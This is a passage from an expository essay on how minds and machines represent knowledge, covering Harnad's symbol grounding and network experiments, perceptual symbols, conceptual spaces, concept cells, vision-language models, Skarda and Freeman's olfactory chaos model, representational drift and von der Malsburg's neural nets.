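He thinks people discriminate between objects using iconic representations, which are inner copies that preserve the shape of the pattern an object casts on the senses. A process can lay one copy over another and measure the mismatch. The copies need to last only a moment, because people compare things that are both in view or that follow each other quickly. But icons are no use for identifying objects, because horses, for example, cast endlessly many shapes on the retina, and these blend gradually into the shapes of mules and donkeys.

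To identify a horse, a person needs a categorical representation. This is the output of a detector that keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things people might confuse with them. Some detectors may be innate, but people must learn most of them. Harnad suggests that a neural network does the learning by adjusting its weights when feedback shows that it has used the wrong name.

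In Harnad's view, a system with many detectors still has no symbols. It has "an inert taxonomy", a set of names that it produces when the right things appear. The names become symbols when the system combines them into statements about what belongs to which category:

zebra = horse & stripes

Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes could use this string to identify a zebra the first time they saw one. The word "zebra" is then connected to the world through "horse" and "stripes". The system also needs a few logical words, such as "not" and "all". Harnad adds that people can revise the detectors later. Even if everyone had first learned the word "gold" from fool's gold, they could still discover better features and find real gold.

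On this account, no single format holds everything a person knows about zebras. The detectors are in a network's weights, the definition is a string of symbols, and the image is mainly an active state.

### Sorting lines into short and long

Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, tested the detector stage with small networks that sorted eight lines by length. They were looking for an effect known from human vision, in which two shades of yellow look more alike than a yellow and a green, even if the difference in wavelength is the same.

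They coded the lines in six ways. Here is a line of length 4 in two of the codes:

```
Thermometer   1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
Place         0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
```

The thermometer code is picture-like, since longer lines fill more units. Lines 3 and 4 differ in one unit, and lines 1 and 8 in seven. In the place code, any two lines differ in exactly two units, so the patterns for similar lengths are no more alike than those for very different lengths. Other versions blurred these codes by letting some activity spill over to neighbouring units.

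Each network first learned to reproduce its input after passing it through a small middle layer. The researchers measured how far apart two lines were in that layer. If line X gives the activity levels x₁, x₂, x₃ and line Y gives y₁, y₂, y₃, the distance is

d(X, Y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)²)

The networks then also learned to call lines 1 to 4 "short" and lines 5 to 8 "long". With all six codes, lines that shared a name moved closer together in the middle layer, and lines with different names moved apart.

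Part of the explanation is geometric. As a network learns to reproduce the lines, the activity patterns that represent them spread as far apart as they can. Each activity level must stay between 0 and 1, so the patterns end up near the edges of a box. To assign two names, the network must divide the box with a flat boundary and move any pattern on the wrong side across it. The learning rule also has its strongest effect on patterns near the boundary.

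In *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, 1995), the networks sorted 12 lines into three categories. In one test, they learned names only for the lines at the ends of each category, such as 1 and 4. A network with the blurred thermometer code then named the lines in between correctly, but one with the unblurred place code didn't. The researchers attribute this to the thermometer code's resemblance to a picture. However, the two codes differ in blur as well as layout, and in the 1991 study the effect spread to untrained lines only when the code was blurred. The overlap between neighbouring lines may therefore matter more than the resemblance.

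Learning a name can evidently change how a network represents the thing it names. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) say in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* that it is not yet clear whether this change is essential to categorising or a by-product. Damper and Harnad found the effect in several kinds of network and suggest that any sufficiently powerful learning system may produce it. If they are right, finding it in people is weak evidence that people convert images into symbols in the way Harnad proposed.

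### A zebra the networks had never seen

The next step was to test whether a new word could get its grounding from words already tied to images. In *A connectionist model for categorical perception and symbol grounding*, Greco, Cangelosi and Harnad trained ten networks to name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles that appeared on a "retina" of 49 units. The networks then learned, from names alone, that "circle" and "square" go with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". When shown the images again, they applied the new words correctly 92% of the time, compared with 63% for control networks that had never learned the shape names. Circles and squares already had fairly similar patterns before naming, which may have helped both groups.

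Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad repeated this with animals in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*. The networks learned to name a horse, a turtle, stripes and spots. Then they learned, again from names alone, that "horse" and "stripes" make a "zebra" and that "turtle" and "spots" make a "sportoise". Eight of the ten networks then named images of both new animals correctly at least half the time. No control network did, although six of the ten reached that level for the zebra alone, perhaps because they were biased towards that name.

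This demonstrates inherited grounding well, but it involves very little combination by rule. Each lesson switched on the units for "horse", "stripes" and "zebra" together. But a scene with a horse behind a striped fence also contains a horse and stripes. To exclude it, the definition must specify that the stripes are on the horse, and the network would need some form of binding, such as a tensor product. Joining concepts with "and" also fails for "toy horse", because a toy horse isn't a horse.

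In *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, Harnad (1992) left it to future research to explain how grounded names combine into propositions. So his networks support the proposal's first step, from images to names, much better than its second, from names to sentences.

### Symbols that remain perceptual

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) argued that the brain does not need to convert perceptions into arbitrary symbols. If people's perceptual memories of dogs both allow them to recognise dogs and give the word "dog" its meaning, an additional, arbitrary symbol for dogs would be unnecessary. Barsalou also objected that nobody had explained how the brain would make this conversion, or found evidence that it does.

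In Barsalou's theory, attention selects one aspect of what a person perceives, such as the shape of a car's door, and the brain stores a record of the neurons that were active for that aspect. Records from many cars build up, organised by where each part belongs. Together they form what he calls a simulator, which can partly reactivate the same neurons when no car is present. This produces a sketchy re-enactment of seeing, hearing or driving a car, which need not be conscious.

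The re-enactment can be less specific than a photograph. Critics of image theories pointed out that people can think of a tiger without thinking of a definite number of stripes. Barsalou replies that some neurons respond to striped patterns however many stripes there are, so a record of those neurons doesn't specify the number.

His perceptual symbols can also combine. To represent a balloon above a cloud, the simulator for "above" provides two regions of space, one over the other, and the simulators for the balloon and the cloud fill them. Swapping the two gives a cloud above a balloon. A region can also contain an arrangement, such as a jet to the left of a cloud. If a person then looks at a real scene and the simulation fits it, she has in effect represented a true proposition.

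Binding by place works well for "above", but it is harder to see how it would work for "John loves Mary", because the lover and the loved don't occupy fixed places. Barsalou could appeal to simulations of whole events with a slot for each participant, but he says his theory doesn't explain how constraints control the combination of concepts.

Kosslyn thought people generate images from a more abstract store, but Barsalou places perceptual records in long-term memory itself. He cites patients whose knowledge of birds was impaired by damage to visual areas, and others whose knowledge of tools was impaired by damage to areas for movement and touch. These cases suggest that sensory areas contribute to knowledge, but other areas may store some of it too. In 2020, Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues studied what sighted people and people blind from birth know about the colours of fruit and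 vegetables. In sighted people, activity in a visual area reflected how similar the colours were. Activity in part of the anterior temporal lobe reflected this similarity in both groups. Sighted people therefore seem to represent the same facts in at least two ways, one of which doesn't depend on having seen colour.

### Colour concepts as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), proposed a geometric level between networks and symbols, a space whose dimensions are qualities. Two colours are close together in this space if they look similar, wherever they are in the visual field. A concept is a region of the space, and a word is a label for the region. Gärdenfors predicts that natural concepts are convex, meaning that anything between two members of a concept is also a member.

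Take colours of equal brightness and describe each with two numbers. The first, a, runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the second, b, runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Suppose that a person stores one typical example of each colour (the numbers are invented):

| Colour | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0 | 8 |
| Green | −6 | 2 |
| Red | 6 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | −6 |

She names a new colour after the nearest typical example. A colour is nearer to yellow than to green if

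a² + (b − 8)² < (a + 6)² + (b − 2)²

The squares of a and b cancel, leaving a + b > 2, so the boundary between yellow and green is the straight line a + b = 2. The boundary between yellow and red is b − a = 2, and the two lines enclose a wedge of yellows. The colours (−2, 6) and (2, 7) are both in the wedge, and so is every colour on the straight line between them. The region for a word that meant "yellow or blue" would not be convex, because the straight line from typical yellow to typical blue passes through grey.

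This model needs to store only four points and a way of measuring distance to assign a name to any colour. It also explains why some colours are better examples of yellow than others, which the symbol YELLOW alone doesn't.

Colour words provide some of the best evidence for convexity. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes how researchers collected colour names from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. Jäger analysed these data in *Natural color categories are convex sets* and found support for convex categories in all the languages. He first reduced the data to a few dominant features, which may have smoothed out some irregular boundaries. In *The evolution of convex categories*, Jäger (2007) also showed that convex categories can evolve as people communicate, so the mind doesn't need a built-in preference for them.

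Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that the convexity requirement is problematic. One difficulty is that the straight boundaries depend on how we measure distance. If one typical example attracts colours from further away than its neighbour does, the weaker one's region can be a disc surrounded by the stronger one's region, which then has a hole and isn't convex. Gärdenfors answered that convexity is a prediction to test, not a condition that every use of the theory must meet. This is a fair reply for colour, but the prediction is much harder to test for "dog" or "promise", because nobody has agreed on the dimensions.

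### Cells that respond to one person

The medial temporal lobe, a brain region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory, contains cells that look like the end point of converting sensory images into symbols. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to plan surgery. One cell responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It also responded to pictures of her masked as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. Researchers now call such cells concept cells.

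The cell's firing doesn't resemble Berry's face or the letters of her name, so in that respect it is like an arbitrary symbol. But it may not stand for her alone. Another cell in the study responded to Jennifer Aniston, and the next day researchers found that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A patient can look at only a limited number of pictures, so nobody knows everything a given cell responds to. Many researchers think these cells form a distributed code, with few of them active at a time.

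The cells' responses also change with experience. In 2015, Matias Ison and colleagues showed patients pictures of people at landmarks. Some cells that had responded only to the person soon began to respond to the landmark as well. A symbol for a person shouldn't start to mean the Eiffel Tower because she once stood there, so these cells may record associations between things. People with severe damage to the hippocampus keep most of their vocabulary, which suggests that the cells there are not the main store of word meanings.

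Recent findings support different accounts. In 2025, Hernan Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that concept cells responded similarly to a person or object across different stories, as we would expect of a symbol, which keeps its identity when its context changes. In the same year, Melissa Franch, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus while people listened to speech. They found that the combined activity of many cells represented the meanings of words, though each cell responded to unrelated kinds of words. These patterns of activity depended on context, as the vectors in a language model do.

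In 2026, Marcel Bausch, Florian Mormann and colleagues described an experiment in which patients read a question, such as which object was bigger, and then compared two pictures. Mostly separate groups of cells represented the pictures and the question. Keeping the two apart could help the brain combine any object with any task, much as a symbol system combines any word with any role. But the experiment didn't test how the brain represents who does what to whom, which is where binding becomes difficult.

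A response to both a face and a name doesn't show that a system can tell the two apart. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

### From image patches to words

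Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, perform a conversion that researchers can examine step by step. The model first cuts the image into patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector v and gradually mixes in information from the other patches. An adapter then converts v into a vector u of the length that the language model uses. In the simplest design, this is a multiplication by a table of learned weights:

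u = Wv

Many models place these vectors in the prompt as if they were words. Others keep them separate, and certain layers of the language model use them as input. Either way, u doesn't have to match the vector of any word, and it can vary continuously. The model produces discrete, arbitrary tokens only when it generates text, such as "(3, 5)" for the position of a dot.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) looked for where information about position gets lost. They gave three open models simple scatter plots with 1 to 16 coloured shapes. The models had to count the shapes, give coordinates, or work out distances, extremes and averages. Average scores ranged from 55% for Llama 3.2 to 69% for InternVL3. All three models always counted a single shape correctly but never counted 16 correctly.

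A simple decoder could read the position of every shape from the vision encoders' activity with 100% accuracy, even when the model's answer was wrong. Decoding accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision's language model and stayed lower in Llama's than in its encoder. It remained fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best at listing coordinates. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is passing information from vision to language.

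That is probably right, but the decoder could detect only information in a simple, linear form, so some of the positions that seemed to disappear may have survived in another form.

Replacing parts of one image's representation with parts of another's gave more direct evidence of what the models use. At the start of the encoder, swapping only the patches that contained shapes was enough to change the answer as expected, because a swap there amounts to editing the image. In later layers, the same swap worked less well and the other patches mattered more. The representation began with a picture-like layout but became more distributed across patches before it reached the language model.

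When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates as text, Llama and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most of the basic tasks. But the coordinates made all three models worse at judging correlations, clusters, curves and outliers in plots of 16 to 128 points. The list contained the positions needed to answer but made the overall shape harder to use, as we would expect from Simon's distinction between informational and computational equivalence.

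Training on 100,000 examples raised the models' scores to between 78% and 86%, so at least part of the weakness came from too little training on the task. The models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

Harnad's scheme avoids some of this loss because the icon remains available alongside the name. People seem to combine the two. In 2015, Gi-Yeul Bae and colleagues found that people remember a shade as closer to a typical example of its colour category than it was. The category wouldn't have distorted their memory if they had kept only an exact copy of the shade, but they also remembered different shades of blue, so they must have kept more than the name.

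### Words for things nobody can see

Combining sensory categories, as with "zebra", is less convincing for "justice" or "game". Wittgenstein argued that no feature is common to all games, and Fodor used similar cases to argue against the idea that people learn concepts by detecting shared features. Harnad replies that sensory categories must have reliable features, or people couldn't sort things as well as they do. He says abstract categories may depend on features that are themselves symbolic. This is possible, but it requires definitions that philosophers have sought for centuries without success.

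A network doesn't need such a definition because it can weigh many features, none of them essential. But the abstract word is then no longer a string like "horse & stripes", and its parts may not be available for reasoning.

Barsalou looks for the missing features in inner experience, where he says attention can record emotions and mental operations such as comparing two things. For example, a person could ground "true" in the experience of hearing a claim, imagining the situation, looking, and finding that what they see matches what they imagined. This works quite well for "true", and perhaps for "doubt" and "promise", but it is hard to see which experience would distinguish "prime number" from "odd number". For such words, a definition in symbols seems more useful than re-enacting an experience.

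### Whether detecting a horse is enough to mean "horse"

Suppose a horse detector also responds to donkeys at dusk. Its response could mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "horse or donkey at dusk" and always be right. Causal connection alone doesn't settle which, because both animals cause the response. Harnad can point to the feedback that trained the detector, which treated responses to donkeys as mistakes. This helps, but the meaning then comes partly from the history of correction and not just from the link between sensor and name.

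*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's solution fails for both classical symbols and the vectors of neural networks. It holds that a state is about something in the world if learning or evolution has given it the function of carrying information about that thing. A camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and a language model trained on human feedback might have such states without one.

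Another reply is that text already contains the structure of the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses the idea that the vector spaces of language models match the way our minds represent things, and that this match could give the models' words meaning. There is some evidence of a match for colour. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour-word vectors in models trained only on text partly matches the arrangement of colours in human perception.

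But a shared structure may not determine which word goes with which colour. In the invented table above, swapping red and green leaves every distance between the four colours unchanged, so a system given only the distances couldn't tell red from green. Real colour space is less symmetrical, and text also connects "red" with blood and "green" with grass, so there may be only one good way to match words to colours. Even then, a text-only model that can state that ripe tomatoes are red can't pick the ripe one out of a box.

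Harnad required that a system's symbols combine systematically, and that the system be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to on the same scale as people. A vision-language model that sorts tomatoes and explains its choice meets part of this standard, whatever format it uses internally. Harnad admitted that even a system that met the whole standard might not have captured "subjective meaning", but he thought no test could get any closer.

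## Smell in rabbits and the case against stored representations

A horse detector like the one Harnad described should respond to a horse in the same way whether the person is about to ride it or run from it. In *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (1987), the philosopher Christine Skarda and the neurophysiologist Walter Freeman presented recordings from rabbits suggesting that smell doesn't work this way. The research had begun as a search for evidence that the brain manipulates symbols, but they ended up arguing that a rabbit stores no copy of an odour, either as a symbol or as an image.

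### Sixty-four electrodes on the olfactory bulb

The olfactory bulb is the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. Skarda and Freeman recorded from five rabbits, each with a grid of 64 electrodes on the surface of its left bulb. The electrodes were half a millimetre apart, and the grid covered about a fifth of the bulb's surface. Each electrode picked up the combined activity of many neurons, which is closely related to how fast the bulb's output cells fire.

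Thirsty rabbits learned to lick when they smelled one odour, because water arrived two seconds later, and only to sniff at another, which brought no water. A sniff sets off a short burst of waves in the olfactory bulb, and the researchers analysed 76 milliseconds of this activity at a time.

All 64 electrodes recorded the same wave during a burst, but at different strengths. The pattern of strengths varied with the odour. In four of the rabbits, the odour could be identified from this pattern far more often than chance. The fifth rabbit never learned to tell the two odours apart, and its patterns didn't distinguish them either. No group of electrodes was especially informative, so the pattern was distributed across the whole grid.

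The patterns also depended on what the odours meant to the rabbit. New patterns appeared only when an odour came with a reward, and then stayed the same from session to session. But when a new odour began to predict water, or an old one stopped predicting it, the patterns for all the odours seemed to change. In *How and Why Brains Create Meaning from Sensory Information* (2004), Freeman called this the most important result of the animal studies. He concluded that the patterns reflect the significance of a stimulus and are "not fixed memory traces".

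However, the change was small, about 7% of the variation between sessions in which the odours had kept their meaning. An effect this small in a few rabbits is little evidence on which to base a general theory of memory.

### How a sniff selects a pattern

Skarda and Freeman explained the patterns with a model based on attractors. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system settles into from many starting points. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, and a pendulum clock returns to its usual swing after a nudge. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin. On a chaotic attractor, a system keeps moving within limits but never repeats itself exactly. Its motion looks random, although fixed equations produce it.

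In the model, the bulb is in low-level chaos between sniffs. Breathing in makes its neurons excite each other more strongly, and the bulb jumps to a state with several attractors, each a regular cycle, one for every odour the rabbit has learned and one for ordinary background air. The incoming odour puts the bulb in the basin of one attractor, and the bulb settles into that attractor's pattern, so the rabbit doesn't need to search through a list of odours. When the rabbit breathes out, the attractors disappear.

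An unfamiliar odour sends the bulb into a more energetic kind of chaos, which Skarda and Freeman describe as an "I don't know" state. If a reward follows, the connections between neurons that were active together grow stronger, and a new attractor forms. In their models, strengthening these connections by 25–40% could make the bulb 40,000 times as sensitive to the odour.

Only this set of strengthened connections lasts between sniffs. The connections don't resemble the pattern they help to produce, which is never exactly the same twice. No process compares the new odour with a stored example. Skarda and Freeman concluded that the concept of representation was "unnecessary as the keystone for explaining the brain and behavior".

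The chaos is the least secure part of the model. The mathematician and neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg replied that he and Gail Carpenter had designed a non-chaotic network that learned new patterns and recognised old ones without a search. Skarda and Freeman answered that his network didn't match the anatomy of the olfactory system, but admitted they had no proof that chaos was essential. The case against stored copies doesn't depend on chaos, because the past-tense network isn't chaotic and keeps no copy of "went" either.

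### Whether the patterns could be symbols

The computer scientist John Barnden, in *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism* (1987), asked why the bulb's patterns couldn't be symbols. Each learned odour pushes the bulb into a distinctive state, and the rest of the brain might combine these states by rule. If the states vary too much to serve as symbols, later areas could extract a symbol from whatever stays constant. Barnden also pointed out that a computer processes symbols even though one can describe its operation entirely in terms of its electronics. In his view, the rabbit model extended connectionism and did not threaten symbolic accounts of higher thought.

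Skarda and Freeman replied that the patterns depended on context, and that nobody knew how to perform logical operations on such symbols. This was a reasonable answer in 1987. But the vectors in a language model also depend on context, and McCoy and colleagues could still change them to move "clever" from one noun to another. So a pattern can depend on context and still have parts that behave like symbols.

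One way to find out whether the bulb's patterns have such parts would have been to have a rabbit smell several learned odours at once. Barnden wanted to know what would happen, but Skarda and Freeman hadn't tried it, because odours can react chemically or merge into a new one, as when butter and vanilla smell like cake.

Two other commentators, Michael Corner and André Noest, suspected that the patterns reflected what the rabbit was about to do rather than what it smelled. When an odour's meaning changed in this experiment, the rabbit's response also changed, from licking to sniffing or the reverse. Skarda and Freeman agreed that the patterns were as closely related to the response as to the odour.

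The neuroscientist Donald Perkel asked how the rest of the brain reads such a changeable pattern, which seems to me the most serious problem. Skarda and Freeman proposed that the bulb's output triggers a similar jump in the olfactory cortex, which begins the selection of a response, but said they didn't yet know how. If they are right, the pattern is a representation in the usual sense, since it stands for an odour with a certain significance and the cortex uses it that way. Their argument then counts against fixed copies of odours but not against representations in general.

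Later work on mice supports the idea that the brain uses patterns of activity in the bulb to recognise smells. In 2020, Edmund Chong, Dmitry Rinberg and colleagues used light to activate chosen spots on the bulb, and trained mice to recognise this artificial "odour". When they altered the pattern, the mice recognised it less reliably, and changes to the spots activated first had the largest effect. But the experiment controlled the input to the bulb, not the waves that Skarda and Freeman had recorded.

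### Odour patterns that drift

The bulb sends much of its output to the piriform cortex, where many researchers expected to find a stable pattern for each odour. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded from single neurons there in mice. The neurons' activity distinguished the odours at any given time, but the response to each odour changed gradually over weeks, which neuroscientists call representational drift.

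The researchers cemented a fine probe to each mouse's skull to follow 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses. On the first day, the researchers trained a program to identify odours from the neurons' activity in the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff. It was right 74% of the time that day, but only 33% of the time by the last day. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

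Schoonover and colleagues also measured the drift as an angle. Let **a** and **b** be lists of the neurons' responses to the same odour on two days, each measured from that day's average. The angle θ between them is given by

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** · **b** is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |**a**| and |**b**| are the lengths of the two lists as arrows. At 0° the patterns have the same shape, and at 90° they are unrelated. After allowing for variation within a day, the researchers found that the angle grew by about 1.3° a day.

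After one odour had been paired with electric shocks, the mice kept trying to escape from it, even though its neural pattern drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. Smelling an odour every day slowed the drift of its pattern from 0.9° to 0.4° a day, but the drift sped up again once the daily exposure stopped.

This seems to support Skarda and Freeman, since the mice remembered the dangerous odour without keeping a fixed pattern for it in the piriform cortex. But they may have kept one somewhere else. Schoonover and colleagues question whether the brain identifies odours in that region. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* mentions the hypothesis that the piriform cortex is more like an area that forms associations than a primary sensory area.

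A changing pattern can also preserve information. Suppose that two neurons respond to two odours as follows, where a negative number means that a neuron fires less than it does at rest (the numbers are invented):

| | Odour A | Odour B |
|---|---|---|
| First day | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| A month later | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Both patterns have turned by 90°. A cell that read only the first neuron would no longer respond to odour A. But the angle between the two patterns is still about 37°, so a reader that turned with them could tell the odours apart as well as before.

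Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, found a rotation of this kind in the mouse bulb. In recordings from mice that had smelled the same odours repeatedly for seven to nine days, responses grew weaker and the patterns for very similar mixtures moved apart, but the overall arrangement of the odours stayed stable. In their model, ordinary learning at the connections between two types of bulb cell was enough to produce these changes. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) also describes drift as a rotation that preserves the relative positions of the responses.

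Rotation can't explain all of the drift in the piriform cortex. The odours that Schoonover and colleagues used were very different from one another, and the relations between the neural patterns they evoked changed too. Any area that relied on those patterns would have to keep relearning them. Researchers also disagree about how much responses in the olfactory bulb drift. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses over months.

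The cause of drift is also uncertain. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* contrasts two possibilities. If connections come and go at random, the patterns should change in no particular direction, but if experience drives the changes, they should move in directions that reflect it. The amount of drift also varies with the stimulus. According to *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024), neurons in the mouse visual cortex responded to moving stripes in much the same way for weeks, while their responses to natural films changed considerably.

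*Wider Than the Sky* uses drift in the piriform cortex to argue against the idea that the brain maps the world. This is a good argument against a fixed map of odours. But a distributed representation doesn't need a map, and the bulb recordings suggest that such a representation can change a lot and still be readable.

### Remembering without retrieving

Drift is easier to reconcile with memory if people don't retrieve stored records. The physician and historian Israel Rosenfield argued in *The Invention of Memory* (1988) that they don't, and that to remember is to construct something new that suits the present situation. He drew on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of how experience selects among groups of neurons. William Clancey, a computer scientist who had worked on rule-based medical programs, developed the idea in a 1991 review of the book. In his view, people produce descriptions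 when they speak, write or imagine, and then interpret them. The rules in his programs were descriptions of what experts do, and he came to doubt that experts had such rules in their heads.

There is good evidence that people reconstruct much of what they remember. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported in 1932 that English readers who retold a Native American story left out unfamiliar details and replaced others, changing canoes to boats, for example. If they had simply retrieved a copy of the text, they would have kept the canoes.

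But reconstruction has to start from something. Kosslyn and Shwartz's program builds a new picture of a chair each time from stored lists of points and propositions. Bartlett's readers could similarly have stored a few propositions about the story and filled the gaps with what they knew about boats. Rosenfield and Clancey therefore have a strong case against stored finished copies, but a weaker one against stored symbols.

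Critics of stored representations could answer that the only lasting part is a tendency, held in the connections, to produce certain activity again. This view would be close to that of Hinton and colleagues, who thought that inactive patterns exist nowhere and that the network re-creates them. It would also explain how someone can recite a poem accurately after 40 years, because the same connections would keep producing the same words. It would still have to explain how the connections rebuild who did what to whom, as well as a familiar smell.

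### Von der Malsburg's four questions

Christoph von der Malsburg, the neuroscientist who raised the binding problem in 1981, agrees that brain activity organises itself, but he thinks it has a definite format. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023), he uses four questions to examine the symbolic and neural traditions. The answers below come from his reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper.

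| Question | Symbolic tradition | Neural tradition |
|---|---|---|
| What is active from moment to moment? | Strings of symbols | Sets of active neurons |
| What lasts? | Rules in a program | The strengths of connections |
| What creates and transforms the active patterns? | A machine that carries out the rules | Neurons that excite and inhibit each other |
| How does the lasting structure change with learning? | No answer | Connections change with the statistics of firing |

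He accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that a set of active neurons alone can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". But he thinks symbol strings have a related problem. To detect what "John loves Mary" has in common with "Peter hates Carl", a system needs the knowledge that John and Peter are people and that loving and hating are attitudes towards people. Human readers supply this knowledge without noticing. A machine would need either symbols with many finer features attached or rules that contain the knowledge, and Fodor and Pylyshyn don't explain where such rules come from.

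That criticism of their paper is fair, but it doesn't apply to the whole symbolic tradition. Pinker and Prince, for example, sketched a program that learned explicit rules for the past tense.

### Nets of neurons that support each other

Von der Malsburg proposes that a mental state is a net, a set of active neurons and the active connections between them. Each neuron in a net stops firing unless at least a few dozen others in the net excite it.

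Nets of this kind would almost never arise by chance. A cortical neuron has about 10,000 incoming connections, and von der Malsburg assumes that about one neuron in 10,000 is active at a time. If the connections were random, an active neuron would have on average

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

active connection, far fewer than it needs. The brain therefore has to build nets through learning. A connection grows stronger when its signals successfully predict that the receiving neuron will fire. Since each neuron accepts only a limited number of active connections within a net, the connections also compete. Over time, the survivors form groups whose members reliably support each other.

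When a signal arrives from the senses, it first activates 10 to 100 times as many neurons as the final net will contain. A wave of inhibition then silences those with too little support. The small example below has six neurons, and each needs two active neighbours to stay on:

```
    A
   / \
  B   C
   \ /
    D---E---F
```

F has only one neighbour, so it stops firing. E then has only one active neighbour, D, so it stops firing too. The remaining four neurons each have two active neighbours, and they form a stable net.

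If the first burst activated 1% of all neurons, a neuron with random connections would have about 100 active connections, enough to survive without belonging to any net. To prevent this, the first burst would have to be smaller or the required support greater.

The smallest fragment of a net is a neuron and its supporters. Fragments combine when they overlap and their neurons support each other. In the visual cortex, a fragment might represent a small, frequently recurring piece of an edge or texture, and many overlapping fragments would cover a whole scene. A large net may occur only once in a lifetime, although nearly all of its fragments have been active before. This is a possible mechanism for Rosenfield's idea, since the brain would store reusable fragments in its connections and assemble a new net from them each time.

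### "John loves Mary" as a net

Nets in different brain areas can also join. Von der Malsburg proposes that one area holds a detailed instance, such as a particular face, while a higher area holds a schema, such as the general layout of a face. The two fit if each neuron in the schema can be paired with one of the same type in the instance, so that neurons connected in the schema are paired with neurons connected in the instance. The nets must be sparse, because if every neuron were connected to every other, any pairing would preserve the connections, and a match would not show that the instance fits the schema.

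In the same way, the net for "John loves Mary" would link the fragments for John to the subject position of a subject–verb–object schema, and those for Mary to the object position. "Mary loves John" would use the same fragments with different links. Connections would therefore pass on excitation, and the pattern of active connections would also be part of what the state represents.

For this to work, connections have to switch on and off quickly. In *Concerning the Neuronal Code*, von der Malsburg (2018) suggested that several neurons could share a meaning and the same inputs from outside their area but have different connections within it. They would compete, and only the one that fitted the rest of the net would stay active. Applied to sentences, this looks rather like the separate John-subject and John-object units that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. But these neurons would be physically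 related through their shared inputs, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's units shared only part of a label.

The idea has had limited testing. Von der Malsburg cites a working simulation that recognises faces by matching nets, but none that handles sentences. Sentences are harder because their parts, unlike the parts of a face, have no natural neighbours to help the system find the right match.

In 2018 he hoped that maps of the brain's wiring would soon reveal many overlapping nets. But he cautioned that scientists have long known how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* are connected and still can't explain its behaviour from the wiring. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected.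 Nets would produce this result, but so would the simpler cell assemblies that Hebb proposed in 1949.

A stronger test would be to interfere with a net while it is active. If von der Malsburg is right, silencing enough of the neurons that support a given neuron should silence it too, even while its sensory input continues. Researchers would also need to find two states with nearly the same active neurons but different active connections, and show that the animal responds differently in each.

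### No representation, or a third format

Skarda and Freeman's theory and von der Malsburg's are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both put the lasting store in connections that strengthen when neurons are active together, and both describe the active state as one the brain settles into rather than looks up. Von der Malsburg calls that state a representation, whereas Skarda and Freeman avoid the word, largely because they associate it with fixed symbols and codes. But they found that the rabbits' patterns carried information about odours, and they expected the cortex to respond to that information.

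The more important difference is whether the active state has parts. A rabbit deciding whether to lick needs to recognise one odour and its significance, and a single pattern across the whole bulb is enough for that. But a person has to keep track of the parts and how they are related to understand who loves whom. Skarda and Freeman said that their model covered only immediate recognition, so their data can't show that thought in general works without structured representations.

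Von der Malsburg's nets have structure and combine features of the older formats. A net in the visual cortex preserves which parts of an image are next to each other, as a picture does, while the net for a sentence has roles and fillers, as a proposition does. Fodor and Pylyshyn might call this a symbol system built from neurons, but a fragment, unlike a classical symbol, is full of detail and can be active only as part of a larger net. The proposal can therefore reasonably be called a "third format", though it has much less direct evidence behind it than the rabbits' patterns do.

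## Where the brain keeps a learned time interval

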